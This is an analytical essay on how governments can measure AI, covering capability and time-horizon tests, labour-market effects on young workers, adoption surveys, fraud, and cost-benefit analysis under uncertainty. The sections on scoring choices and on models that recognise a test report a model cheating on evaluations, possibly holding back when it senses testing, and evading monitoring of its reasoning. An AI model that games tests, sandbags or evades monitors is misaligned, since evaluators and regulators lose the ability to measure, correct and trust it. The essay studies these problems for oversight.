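AISI's network test covers only the first of Bernardi and colleagues' five steps from a capability to the damage it causes. It doesn't show who will get access to a model, how many of them are criminals, or how many companies are defended as poorly as the simulated one. Security teams also use the same AI skill to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do, and AISI reports that these teams have made significant advances with recent models. A higher test score could therefore be followed by more successful attacks or fewer, depending on whether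 attackers or security teams use the model first.

Officials can still use tests to decide where to look. If a model can complete the simulated attack, a government has reason to check how many hospitals have equally weak networks. If models repeatedly fail at a task despite serious attempts to help them succeed, the government can put its effort elsewhere for a while. But officials have to repeat such tests, because a failure may be due to a small budget or poor instructions.

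### How long a task can a model finish?

A count of completed steps is meaningful only within one simulated network, so METR, the nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's agents, compares models across many tasks by how long the tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

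METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. One way to write this curve is *p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*), where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of eight hours and a *k* of 1, the model would finish half of all eight-hour tasks, 80 percent of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of 32-hour tasks. The horizon is based on the time people need, so it doesn't measure how long the model works.

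AISI estimates how long a hacking exercise AI systems can complete, measured by the time it would take a person, and usually requires an 80 percent success rate. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend. But AISI has timed people on only a little over a third of its exercises and relies on experts' estimates for the rest.

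Evaluators can estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which it starts to fail, only if they have tasks that it fails. AISI's set has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. A curve fitted to those results could put the horizon at 15 hours or 150 almost equally well. To keep horizons measurable, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the limit in the network test. It acknowledges that this understates what the models can do.

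Other tests have the same problem. In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed that the company's new model "saturates" Tier 4 of the FrontierMath problems with a score of 98 percent, and reported a score of 100 percent on a test of hacking skills. If two models both score 100 percent, the test can't show which is more dangerous. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the title of METR's November 2026 update that "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly" and "are getting harder to measure".

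METR added longer and more open-ended tasks when it updated its time horizon measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did much worse on tasks that require judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked the models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

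**Scoring choices.** In June 2026 METR reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had tested before release. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a flaw in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of doing the work. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

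| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Without the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most, which is why the range in the second row is so wide. METR still judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

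The best rule depends on what officials want to know. An employment ministry that wants to know whether a model can do a programmer's job should count cheating as failure, because an employer would not accept the result. A security agency should take more interest in the cheating, since a model that finds unexpected flaws in a test may also find them in a bank's software. An official summary that gave only the 11.3-hour figure would omit the cheating.

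The software around a model can also change its score. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent with one set of supporting software and 62.7 percent with another on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles meant to measure how efficiently AI learns something new. The lower score came from the standard software that the puzzles' organisers use for all developers, so it gives a fairer comparison between models. The higher score may better indicate what a customer with good tools could achieve.

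Evaluators prefer tasks that a computer can mark. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this selects clear-cut problems and exaggerates what AI can do at work. His evidence includes OpenAI's records of its own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. That would put the 50 percent horizon, the length of task that agents complete half the time, at only a few hours, compared with roughly a week in METR's tests.

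Naam is probably right that there is a gap, and METR's results on judgment suggest the same. The size of the gap is less certain, because OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the human working times itself, on tasks that nobody outside the company can check. The estimated success rates also rose quickly, from 23 and 13 percent in March. They varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring model training to 25 percent for writing the code that runs models for customers. A labour ministry would learn more from this breakdown than from any single horizon.

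### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Regulators have seen this assumption fail with cars. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, but language models can learn to distinguish tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it, perhaps because they train on many artificial tasks.

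METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason extensively about its test environment. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's safety document for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reports more signs of such awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. He also notes that outside testers of the new model's biological skills reached different conclusions, from large improvements to a mixture of gains and losses. His best guess is that the model held back because it sensed it was being tested. That is possible, but he offers no direct proof, and testers who use different questions often get different results.

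A model that recognises a test could hold back and seem less capable than it is, or behave unusually well and seem safer than it is. Evaluators can read the model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test, but the same OpenAI document says that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading that kind of monitoring in some tests. Officials can also compare results from before release with what users report afterwards, but that comparison comes too late if the harm is severe.

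METR was partly reassured that the cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol was easy to see and that OpenAI reported it. If a future model showed much less of it, evaluators could not tell whether the model had improved or had learned to avoid detection. METR thinks tests before release cannot settle this and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

METR worked under terms that limited what it could publish, as it did in its later inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of METR's conclusions, but it asks readers not to treat the work as formal oversight. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) recommends that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, partly because of this kind of dependence.

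## Measuring effects on work, the economy and public life

Tests of a model, even those officials run themselves, show only what it could do. To find out what AI is already doing to hiring, wages or crime, officials have to study people who live with it, and they lack the control groups used in the biology and persuasion experiments. OpenAI released ChatGPT to most of the world at once in November 2022, so analysts have to estimate what would have happened in the United States without it.

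Economists can compare the same workers before and after ChatGPT's release, but American interest rates began to rise eight months earlier, and employers were still adjusting to the pandemic. They can compare jobs in which AI is useful with jobs in which it is not, but programmers differ from roofers in many other ways. They can also compare firms that bought AI with firms that did not, but a growing firm may buy more of everything, including AI. Economists have used all three comparisons to study whether AI is reducing the number of jobs for young people, and their answers conflict.

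### The shortage of junior jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. The economists sorted occupations into five groups by "exposure", an estimate of how much of a job's work a language model could do.

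Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The same calculation a year earlier gave a shortfall of 15 percent.

Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent, so the records contain no sign of mass job losses. Young people's employment fell mostly because firms hired fewer of them rather than dismissing them. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI. Young people's employment held steady or grew in occupations where people mostly use AI to help them work.

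Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. They caution that exposed jobs were already losing ground before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth, and it had lost that gain by late 2022. But the relative decline then continued for about another 17 points, which a simple return to normal does not explain.

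The gap between the most and least exposed fifths is about 18 points, but it falls to 9 when the economists adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation. This adjustment removes part of AI's real effect if a degree mainly indicates textbook knowledge that AI can replace, but the smaller figure is the better one if a degree mainly indicates that the pandemic disrupted students' education. The economists cannot tell from the payroll records which interpretation is right.

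Third, the gap is much smaller in official data. For 2022 to 2024, the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, shows a gap of about 2 points, compared with 13 points in the ADP records. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, and differ most in education, health and public administration. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its respondents may explain some of the difference. The 19 percent figure therefore describes the firms in ADP's records well, but it is doubtful for the whole country.

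### Remote work as a rival explanation

Working from home also spread quickly, and mostly in the same occupations. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Its rankings of occupations by exposure to AI and by suitability for remote work had a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

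Lambert and Schindler first estimated the effects of AI and remote work separately. For each, moving from an occupation with exposure well below average to one well above it, a gap of two standard deviations, was associated with a fall of around 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they included both in one statistical model, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

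Lambert and Schindler explain the result with a simple model of hiring. A junior employee takes up some of a senior colleague's time, and a firm accepts this partly because the junior will become a senior. Remote work makes supervision harder and learning slower, so hiring a junior costs the firm more and the benefit comes later. As a further check, they compared firms with a similar mix of occupations and found that those that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors.

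The timing also supports their account. The economist David Deming notes in Fork Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the junior share of new hires was already about 5 percentage points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out. According to The Daily Upside's *Don't Blame AI for Youth Unemployment as Low-Hire, Low-Fire Job Market Continues*, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attributes 64 percent of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work.

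Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation on their own records. Adjusting for remote work reduced the 18-point gap only to about 15 points. When they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted fewer junior hires. Lambert and Schindler took job histories from online CVs and judged seniority from the post and the person's career, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records and judged seniority by age. These differences probably explain the disagreement more than the statistical methods do.

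The most informative jobs are those that only one of the two explanations covers:

| Type of job | Examples | If AI is the cause | If remote work is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed to AI, can be remote | Software developers | Fewer juniors | Fewer juniors |
| Exposed to AI, on site | Bank tellers, receptionists | Fewer juniors | No change |
| Little exposed, can be remote | Family therapists, lawyers | No change | Fewer juniors |
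| Little exposed, on site | Electricians, janitors | No change | No change |

The two rankings are so similar that relatively few occupations fall in the middle rows. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did find slower growth for young workers in the more exposed on-site jobs, which supports AI as a cause. But online banking was replacing tellers long before ChatGPT, so even this comparison needs its own baseline.

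Others attribute this to the economy. Iscenko and Millet (2026) call the Stanford diagnosis flawed and suggested that the economists check whether rising interest rates explained the pattern. The 18-point gap was almost unchanged after this check, but the measure of interest-rate sensitivity used pre-2020 data and may not suit office work well.

### Why graduate unemployment has not jumped

If AI were making first jobs harder to get, more graduates might be out of work. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for this in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. They studied people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education, and compared June to August 2026 with the same months in earlier years. Summer matters because new graduates look for work then,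 and their unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year.

Fairlie and Wu found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates in summer 2026. The rate was 7.3 percent, according to Reporter.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων;*. In earlier summers since 2022 it had ranged from 6.3 to 7.8 percent, according to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking added nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment was higher in occupations that allow remote work.

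This result and the 19 percent gap can both be correct. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and then five who would have become programmers become nurses instead. The groups now number 95 and 105. Nobody is unemployed, but the gap is 10 points because each person who switches lowers one group and raises the other. Some of this switching seems to have happened. In the ADP firms, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2 percent, since growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss in more exposed ones.

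The unemployment rate can also miss harm. A graduate who takes a café job counts as employed, and one who stays at university because hiring is slow drops out of Fairlie and Wu's sample. The survey records an unemployed person's last occupation, so a graduate who has never worked doesn't add to the unemployment rate of any occupation, whether or not it is exposed to AI.

The choice of comparison group also causes problems. *Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a labour-oriented think tank, argues that AI is probably not to blame for rising unemployment among young graduates because unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees. That reasoning holds only if AI has not hurt young non-graduates. Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, find that the decline in employment in exposed occupations was among young workers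 without a degree, while graduates gained jobs overall but also lost them more often. Fairlie and Wu used young non-graduates as one of their comparison groups, so if AI has hurt both graduates and non-graduates, that comparison will understate the damage.

### The data that would separate the explanations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal data would be frequent records of every job in the country, with each worker's age and occupation. To separate the effects of AI from those of remote work, the records would also need to show when each employer adopted AI, for which tasks, and how many of its staff worked from home. The researchers could not add this information to their payroll records because ADP, which supplied the data, removes the names of the firms.

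In a study cited by Lambert and Schindler, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys about AI use to the Danish government's employment records. They found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. The results may not hold in a larger country with a different labour market, but the method would work in any country that keeps such records.

Knowing which firms use AI is not enough to measure its effect on employment. Humlum also points to a study of more than 21,000 American firms by the finance company Ramp and the workforce data company Revelio Labs, described in NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). At the firms that invested most in AI, entry-level employment grew by 12 percent in the two years after they adopted it. Those firms may have been growing anyway. They may also have taken business from rivals that then hired fewer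 people, which would appear as a gain in a comparison of firms.

American employers already report every worker's pay each quarter for unemployment insurance, but most states do not require them to report the worker's occupation. Adding that one field would be cheap compared with a new survey. A government could also run an experiment in its own offices by giving AI tools to some of them, chosen at random, a year before the others. The offices still waiting would show what would have happened without AI, though the result would apply only to government offices.

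### How a new question broke the series on business use

Any such comparison needs a reliable record of who uses AI and when they started. The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they use AI, as part of its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. When it first asked in September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT came out, 3.7 percent of firms said they used AI "in producing goods or services", according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*. By that definition, use had reached 10 percent by September 2025, according to the Economic Innovation Group (EIG).

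In November 2025 the Census Bureau began to ask about AI "in any business function", and the rate became 17.3 percent. The new wording must account for most of the increase of almost three quarters in two months. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a bureau working paper, puts use at 18 percent of firms from November 2025 to January 2026, with 22 percent expected within six months. The rate stayed between 17 and 20 percent from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

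The new question is better, because a shop that uses AI for its accounts or advertising was probably right to answer no to the old one. But nobody knows what answers the new question would have produced in 2023, when officials most needed a baseline. The series also can't show whether growth in AI use sped up at the end of 2025. Statisticians can avoid such a break by randomly splitting the sample between the two wordings for a few months, then using the ratio between the results to adjust the older figures.

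Whether a survey counts firms or workers affects the estimated rate of AI adoption even more than the wording of its questions. If one firm with 91 employees uses AI and nine firms with one employee each do not, 10 percent of firms use it, but 91 percent of workers have an employer that does. Weighting firms by employment raises the Census Bureau's estimate from 18 percent to 32 percent. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18 percent with a survey of individuals, about 41 percent of whom used generative AI for work in November 2025. Some of them presumably did so without telling their employer.

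Other governments also survey firms about AI. Britain's Office for National Statistics has done so since September 2023. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, runs an annual survey of firms with at least ten employees, and found that 8 percent used AI in 2023 and 20 percent in 2025. The 2025 figure looks close to the American rate, but the two are not directly comparable because the Census Bureau includes the smallest firms, which use AI less than large ones.

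Britain would find it harder than the United States to repeat the studies of young workers. So few people answered its main labour survey in 2023 that the statistics office stopped publishing results from it for several months. A breakdown by age and occupation needs far more responses than a national unemployment rate.

### What developers' records add

Surveys of firms show whether a company uses AI but little about how, while AI developers can see much more. The Anthropic Economic Index, Anthropic's published data on the use of Claude, sorts conversations by work task and records whether the person handed the task over or worked on it with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this data, which no government survey could have provided, to find that young workers' employment fell most in occupations where AI takes over whole tasks.

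| Source | Coverage | Who controls it | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau business survey | A representative sample of US firms | Government | Every two weeks |
| Current Population Survey | A sample of US households, with few young workers in any one occupation | Government | Monthly |
| ADP payroll records | Millions of workers, very few of them in tiny firms | ADP, which may check research for confidential data before publication | Monthly |
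| Anthropic Economic Index | Users of Claude | Anthropic | Every few months |

Developers' records are detailed but not necessarily faster, and one company's records can give a false picture of the whole market. If programmers move from Claude to ChatGPT, Anthropic's records will show less programming even if the total amount of AI-assisted programming has not changed. Percentages can also mislead. If programming falls from 40 to 30 percent of conversations while the total number of conversations doubles, the number of programming conversations has grown by half.

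Anthropic also chooses how to define a task, and its own model sorts the conversations. The company has an interest in how the public sees AI's effect on jobs, though it is not obvious whether that would lead it to overstate or understate the effect, since a company may want its product to look both powerful and harmless. A statistical office could reduce both problems by giving all the large developers one set of categories and publishing only the combined totals. Officials would also need a sample of the conversations, with personal details removed, to check the sorting.

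### Fraud

There is much less evidence about AI's effects outside the economy. Even voice-cloning fraud is hard to measure, though it should be one of the easier harms to count because the victim loses a specific sum on a specific day. UK Finance, the British banks' trade association, recorded losses of about £460 million in 2023 and £450 million in 2024 from scams in which victims made the transfer themselves. The totals do not show how much of this involved AI, because banks record the payment but usually cannot know how the criminal produced the voice or message, and often the victim cannot know either.

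Officials can therefore learn almost nothing about AI from the small fall. Cloned voices might have added tens of millions to the losses while better warnings from banks saved slightly more, or criminals might hardly have used cloned voices. Police figures are also incomplete because many victims never report the crime. The Crime Survey for England and Wales avoids that problem by asking a sample of the public about their experience, but it still depends on what victims noticed.

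A government could get a rough answer by running detection software on a random sample of recorded scam calls each year. The software could make mistakes as long as officials knew its error rates. For example, if it catches 80 percent of cloned voices, wrongly flags 5 percent of real ones, and flags 35 percent of the sampled calls, the true share of cloned voices is (35 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 40 percent. Officials would have to measure the error rates again every year because the clones will improve. They would also need to estimate how many of the crimes would have happened without cloning.

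Effects on public debate are harder still to measure, because only the developers could count the voters who discuss politics with a chatbot.

### Alarms set in advance

Labour data are good enough for officials to monitor continuously, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues already update a public set of indicators every month. Some proposals also set in advance the figure at which a government should act. In June 2026 Anthropic published a policy framework with three tiers tied to the level of unemployment, according to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog that also noted the company's interest in the subject. A threshold is attractive because officials who judge each month's data separately can always find a reason to delay.

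Economists have some experience with such rules. In 2019 Claudia Sahm, then at the Federal Reserve, proposed automatic payments to households once the three-month average of the unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its low of the previous 12 months. That threshold had reliably marked the start of past American recessions, but unemployment crossed it in mid-2024 and no recession followed.

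Sahm's rule would also be poor at detecting what the payroll records show. Suppose 22- to 25-year-olds make up 8 percent of the workforce and their unemployment rate rises by five points, a severe increase for them. The national rate would rise by only 0.4 points, too little to trigger the rule.

A narrower indicator would catch the change but would also produce more false alarms. An alarm that compared young graduates' unemployment in June with the rate in May would go off almost every summer. An alarm set to go off at a 10-point relative fall in young people's exposed jobs would probably have done so before ChatGPT existed, as the pandemic boom faded. If a government had set a threshold of 15 percent for firms' use of AI, the measured rate would have crossed it in November 2025 because the Census Bureau reworded a question. Officials can find most of these faults with little effort by testing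 a proposed rule on past data before they adopt it.

An alarm of this kind doesn't identify the cause, so the response has to suit what officials know. Crossing a low threshold could trigger a quick inquiry, such as a survey of firms that have stopped hiring juniors. Crossing a higher one could release money for training or income support, which young people without work need whether the cause is AI, remote work or high interest rates. But a tax or restriction on AI would not bring the jobs back if remote work were the cause.

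## Weighing benefits against harms of unknown probability

Even if officials knew exactly how many junior jobs AI had replaced and how many company networks it could break into, they would still have to decide whether a test, a delay or a restriction was worth its cost. In a regulatory impact assessment, analysts approach that decision with cost-benefit analysis. They express the good and bad effects of each option in money, discount the later ones and add everything up to get the option's net present value:

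NPV = Σ (*B*ₜ − *C*ₜ) / (1 + *r*)^*t*

*B*ₜ and *C*ₜ are the benefits and costs in year *t*, *r* is the discount rate, and Σ is the sum over all years. Suppose a safety rule costs $100 million now and saves $30 million a year for the next four years. At a discount rate of 3 percent, its net present value is about $11.5 million. When an outcome is uncertain, the analyst multiplies its value by its probability. If there is only a 90 percent chance that the savings will arrive, the rule's expected net present value falls to about $0.4 million.

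American regulators have relied on cost-benefit analysis since 1981, but Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) points out that it works well only when somebody can estimate the probabilities with reasonable confidence. Boiler inspectors can use records of past explosions to do this, but nobody has such records for an AI system that helps to start a pandemic or escapes human control.

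### Why the arithmetic strains

If a loss is large enough, a small change in its estimated probability can reverse the result of a cost-benefit comparison. Suppose an AI disaster would cost $1 trillion, and two experts both call it "very unlikely," but one means a yearly chance of 0.01 percent and the other means 1 percent. The expected loss is $100 million a year under the first estimate and $10 billion under the second.

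Discounting has a similar effect on distant losses. A $1 trillion loss a hundred years from now counts as about $52 billion today at 3 percent and $1.2 billion at 7 percent. LawAI, a legal research institute, wanted the White House to include catastrophic and existential risks in its guidance, even those far in the future, and to use a zero discount rate for irreversible effects in a narrow set of cases. But at a zero rate, a tiny chance of permanent harm to every later generation could outweigh any benefit to people alive now, so much would depend on who decided which cases qualified.

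The benefits of advanced AI are also uncertain. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) reports forecasts that AI will add anywhere from 0.1 to 30 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade. After ten years, the economy would be about 1 percent larger than it would have been without AI under the lowest forecast, and roughly 13 times as large under the highest. An analyst could justify almost any policy by choosing a forecast from this range.

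The 2003 version of Circular A-4, the official US guidance on regulatory analysis, is now in force again. It tells agencies that cannot estimate probabilities to present several plausible scenarios. In *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2022), the legal scholar Daniel Farber criticises it for not explaining how to construct the scenarios or what to do with the results.

### Working backwards from the cost

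Analysts who do not know a probability can calculate how high it would have to be for a policy's benefits to equal its costs. American agencies already use this method, called break-even analysis, quite widely. As a hypothetical example, suppose a testing and inspection regime costs $2 billion a year and is meant to prevent a $1 trillion disaster. It breaks even if it reduces the yearly chance of the disaster by 0.2 percentage points ($2 billion / $1 trillion), for example from 1 percent to 0.8 percent.

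If the regime also delays useful products, costing the public $10 billion a year, its total cost rises to $12 billion, and it must reduce the yearly chance of harm by 1.2 percentage points to break even. If the chance was already below 1.2 percent, the regime would cost more than it saves even if it removed the danger entirely.

Whether the regime is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the risk, which people often confuse with the size of the risk. Someone who puts the yearly chance of disaster at 10 percent but thinks inspectors would find nothing should oppose the regime, while someone who puts it at 1.5 percent and thinks inspectors would catch nearly everything should support it.

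Break-even analysis can settle a case when officials know only a range for the probability. Suppose they agree that the yearly chance of the disaster is between 1 and 5 percent and that the regime would halve it. The regime would then reduce the chance by 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points. If it costs $2 billion, it is worth its cost across the whole range. If it costs $12 billion, it is worth its cost at the top of the range but not at the bottom. These officials would learn more from studying the cost of delay than from debating the probability further.

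Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who headed OIRA from 2009 to 2012, gives a similar example in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024). If certain uses of AI would cost society $500 million and bring benefits between $600 million and $500 billion, banning them would be a mistake even at the lowest estimate of benefits. But if both the costs and the benefits could be anything from zero to $900 billion, Sunstein concedes that break-even analysis cannot solve the problem.

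The same method can estimate how much forgoing autonomous AI would have to reduce risk to be worthwhile. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compared a future in which AI remains a tool for people with one in which AI agents work autonomously. Economies in which agents made up at least 90 percent of the research workforce gained a growth advantage of 25 percentage points or more by 2045. Sytsma calculated that forgoing autonomous AI until 2045 would be worthwhile only if benefits outside his model, such as safety or stability, were worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP. If a catastrophe would cost 40 years of GDP, a figure invented for illustration, then forgoing autonomous AI would have to cut its probability over the period by 3 to 7 percentage points. People who put that probability at around 10 percent might find this tradeoff reasonable, while those who put it at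 1 percent would not.

### What a test is worth

In *We Test An Imagined Regulatory Future* (2022), Sunstein recalls asking the leader of a large company about cost-benefit analysis. The executive replied that his company did not and could not do it, explaining, "We test."

An analyst can value a test by how much the information it provides is expected to improve a decision. This value of information is the expected result of the best decision with the information minus the expected result of the best decision without it.

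Suppose a regulator can release or withhold a new model, and 90 percent of models like it are safe. Releasing a safe model yields a gain of $10 billion, releasing an unsafe one causes a loss of $200 billion, and withholding either yields 0. All these figures are invented. Without a test, releasing the model has an expected value of 0.9 × $10 billion − 0.1 × $200 billion, or −$11 billion, so the regulator withholds it.

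The regulator could also use a test that catches 80 percent of unsafe models and wrongly fails 10 percent of safe ones. There is then an 81 percent chance that the model is safe and passes, and a 2 percent chance that it is unsafe and passes. If the regulator releases only models that pass, the expected value is 0.81 × 10 − 0.02 × 200, or 4.1. The expected value without the test was 0, so the test is worth 4.1, while a perfect test would be worth 9.

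In this example, a test that catches only 50 percent of unsafe models has no value, because it cannot change the regulator's decision. Unsafe models pass in 5 percent of cases, so releasing models that pass has an expected value of 8.1 − 10, or −1.9. The regulator would therefore withhold a model whether it passed or failed. The test becomes useful only when it catches about 60 percent of unsafe models. Real evaluators seldom know what share of unsafe models their tests catch, partly because some models can recognise a test.

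The value of the better test also depends on how common unsafe models are, which is the number nobody knows:

| Share of models that are unsafe | Best choice without a test | Expected value without the test | Expected value with the test | What the test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | Release | 7.9 | 8.5 | 0.6 |
| 5 percent | Withhold | 0 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 10 percent | Withhold | 0 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
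| 20 percent | Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The test is most valuable when the regulator would be nearly undecided without it. If 1 percent of models are unsafe, the test adds little, because release is already a good bet and the test blocks some safe models. If 20 percent are unsafe, too many of them pass for the regulator to trust a pass. But officials can act on a rough range. If the test costs 1, it is worth running when the true share of unsafe models is between about 1.2 and 16 percent.

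These sums suggest assessment can be a good investment for a government that knows very little, if the test is good enough to change a decision. Climate researchers have reached a similar result. Farber cites an estimate that early information about where climate thresholds lie could be worth up to 3 percent of annual world output.

Waiting for information has drawbacks too, which depend on what happens in the meantime. The 2003 circular suggests that agencies consider deferring a rule until they have better data, but acknowledges that delay has costs. If an agency defers a rule on advanced AI, the technology keeps spreading and the public bears the risk. If a regulator defers the release of a model, the public goes without its benefits. Supporters and opponents of regulation can therefore both argue for waiting for more evidence, and neither can claim that waiting is the neutral choice.

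### The dispute over cost-benefit analysis

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the legal scholar McGinnis, who sees "an overwhelming case against the current regulation of AI for existential risks" because regulation would hinder progress that brings extraordinary benefits. The break-even example supports part of this argument, since delay cost five times as much as running the regime. But an overwhelming case would also require good evidence that regulation could reduce the risk only slightly, and nobody has such evidence.

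*Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, which argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI, responds that the law requires measures to be cost-effective, not to have benefits that exceed their costs. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, an environmental agreement, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against irreversible damage. A measure is cost-effective if it reaches a goal at the lowest cost, whether or not the goal itself is worth that cost. If two inspection regimes would make a disaster equally unlikely, a government should choose the cheaper one. This test is easier to apply because it requires no estimate of the disaster's probability. But it does not determine how ambitious the goal should be, which is what McGinnis and his opponents disagree about.

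Critics within risk management object on more technical grounds, and Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to high uncertainty. Farber shares much of this concern but does not want to leave the decision to officials' intuition, because he doubts that people can judge scenarios far outside their experience without some analytical help. He also thinks that reformers are more likely to persuade OIRA if they use the economic language its staff prefer, and that a crude estimate of a catastrophe is better than leaving it out for the sake of rigour.

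Farber's last point is the best defence of the method. An analyst who writes down "$1 trillion" and "1 percent" may be wrong, but other people can dispute the numbers. They can't check the estimate an official makes by simply feeling that a danger is remote.

### Deciding without probabilities

Economists disagree about whether unknown probabilities pose a special problem. Milton Friedman thought that we can treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every possible event. If he was right, officials should use their best guess. Sunstein disagrees, and follows the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they do not. Sunstein accepts that one can infer probabilities from anybody's choices, but says that one can also infer them from the choices of his two Labradors. Such inferences do not show that the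 dogs know the odds, or that a regulator should act on numbers obtained that way.

A classic experiment supports Sunstein's description of how people behave. Participants bet on the colour of a ball drawn from one of two urns, one with equal numbers of red and blue balls and the other with an unknown mixture. Most prefer the known urn whichever colour they have to bet on. This is inconsistent, because anyone who avoids the unknown urn when betting on red, thinking that fewer than half its balls are red, should choose it when betting on blue. Farber thinks this caution is often sensible outside the laboratory. When two expert models of the same danger produce completely different results, the most likely explanation is that nobody understands the danger very well, and both models may be wrong.

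The simplest rule for deciding without probabilities is maximin: choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with a choice between two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. Without knowing the odds, most people would choose the second. Gardiner, following John Rawls, defends the rule only when three conditions hold: nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people care little about what they give up by avoiding it.

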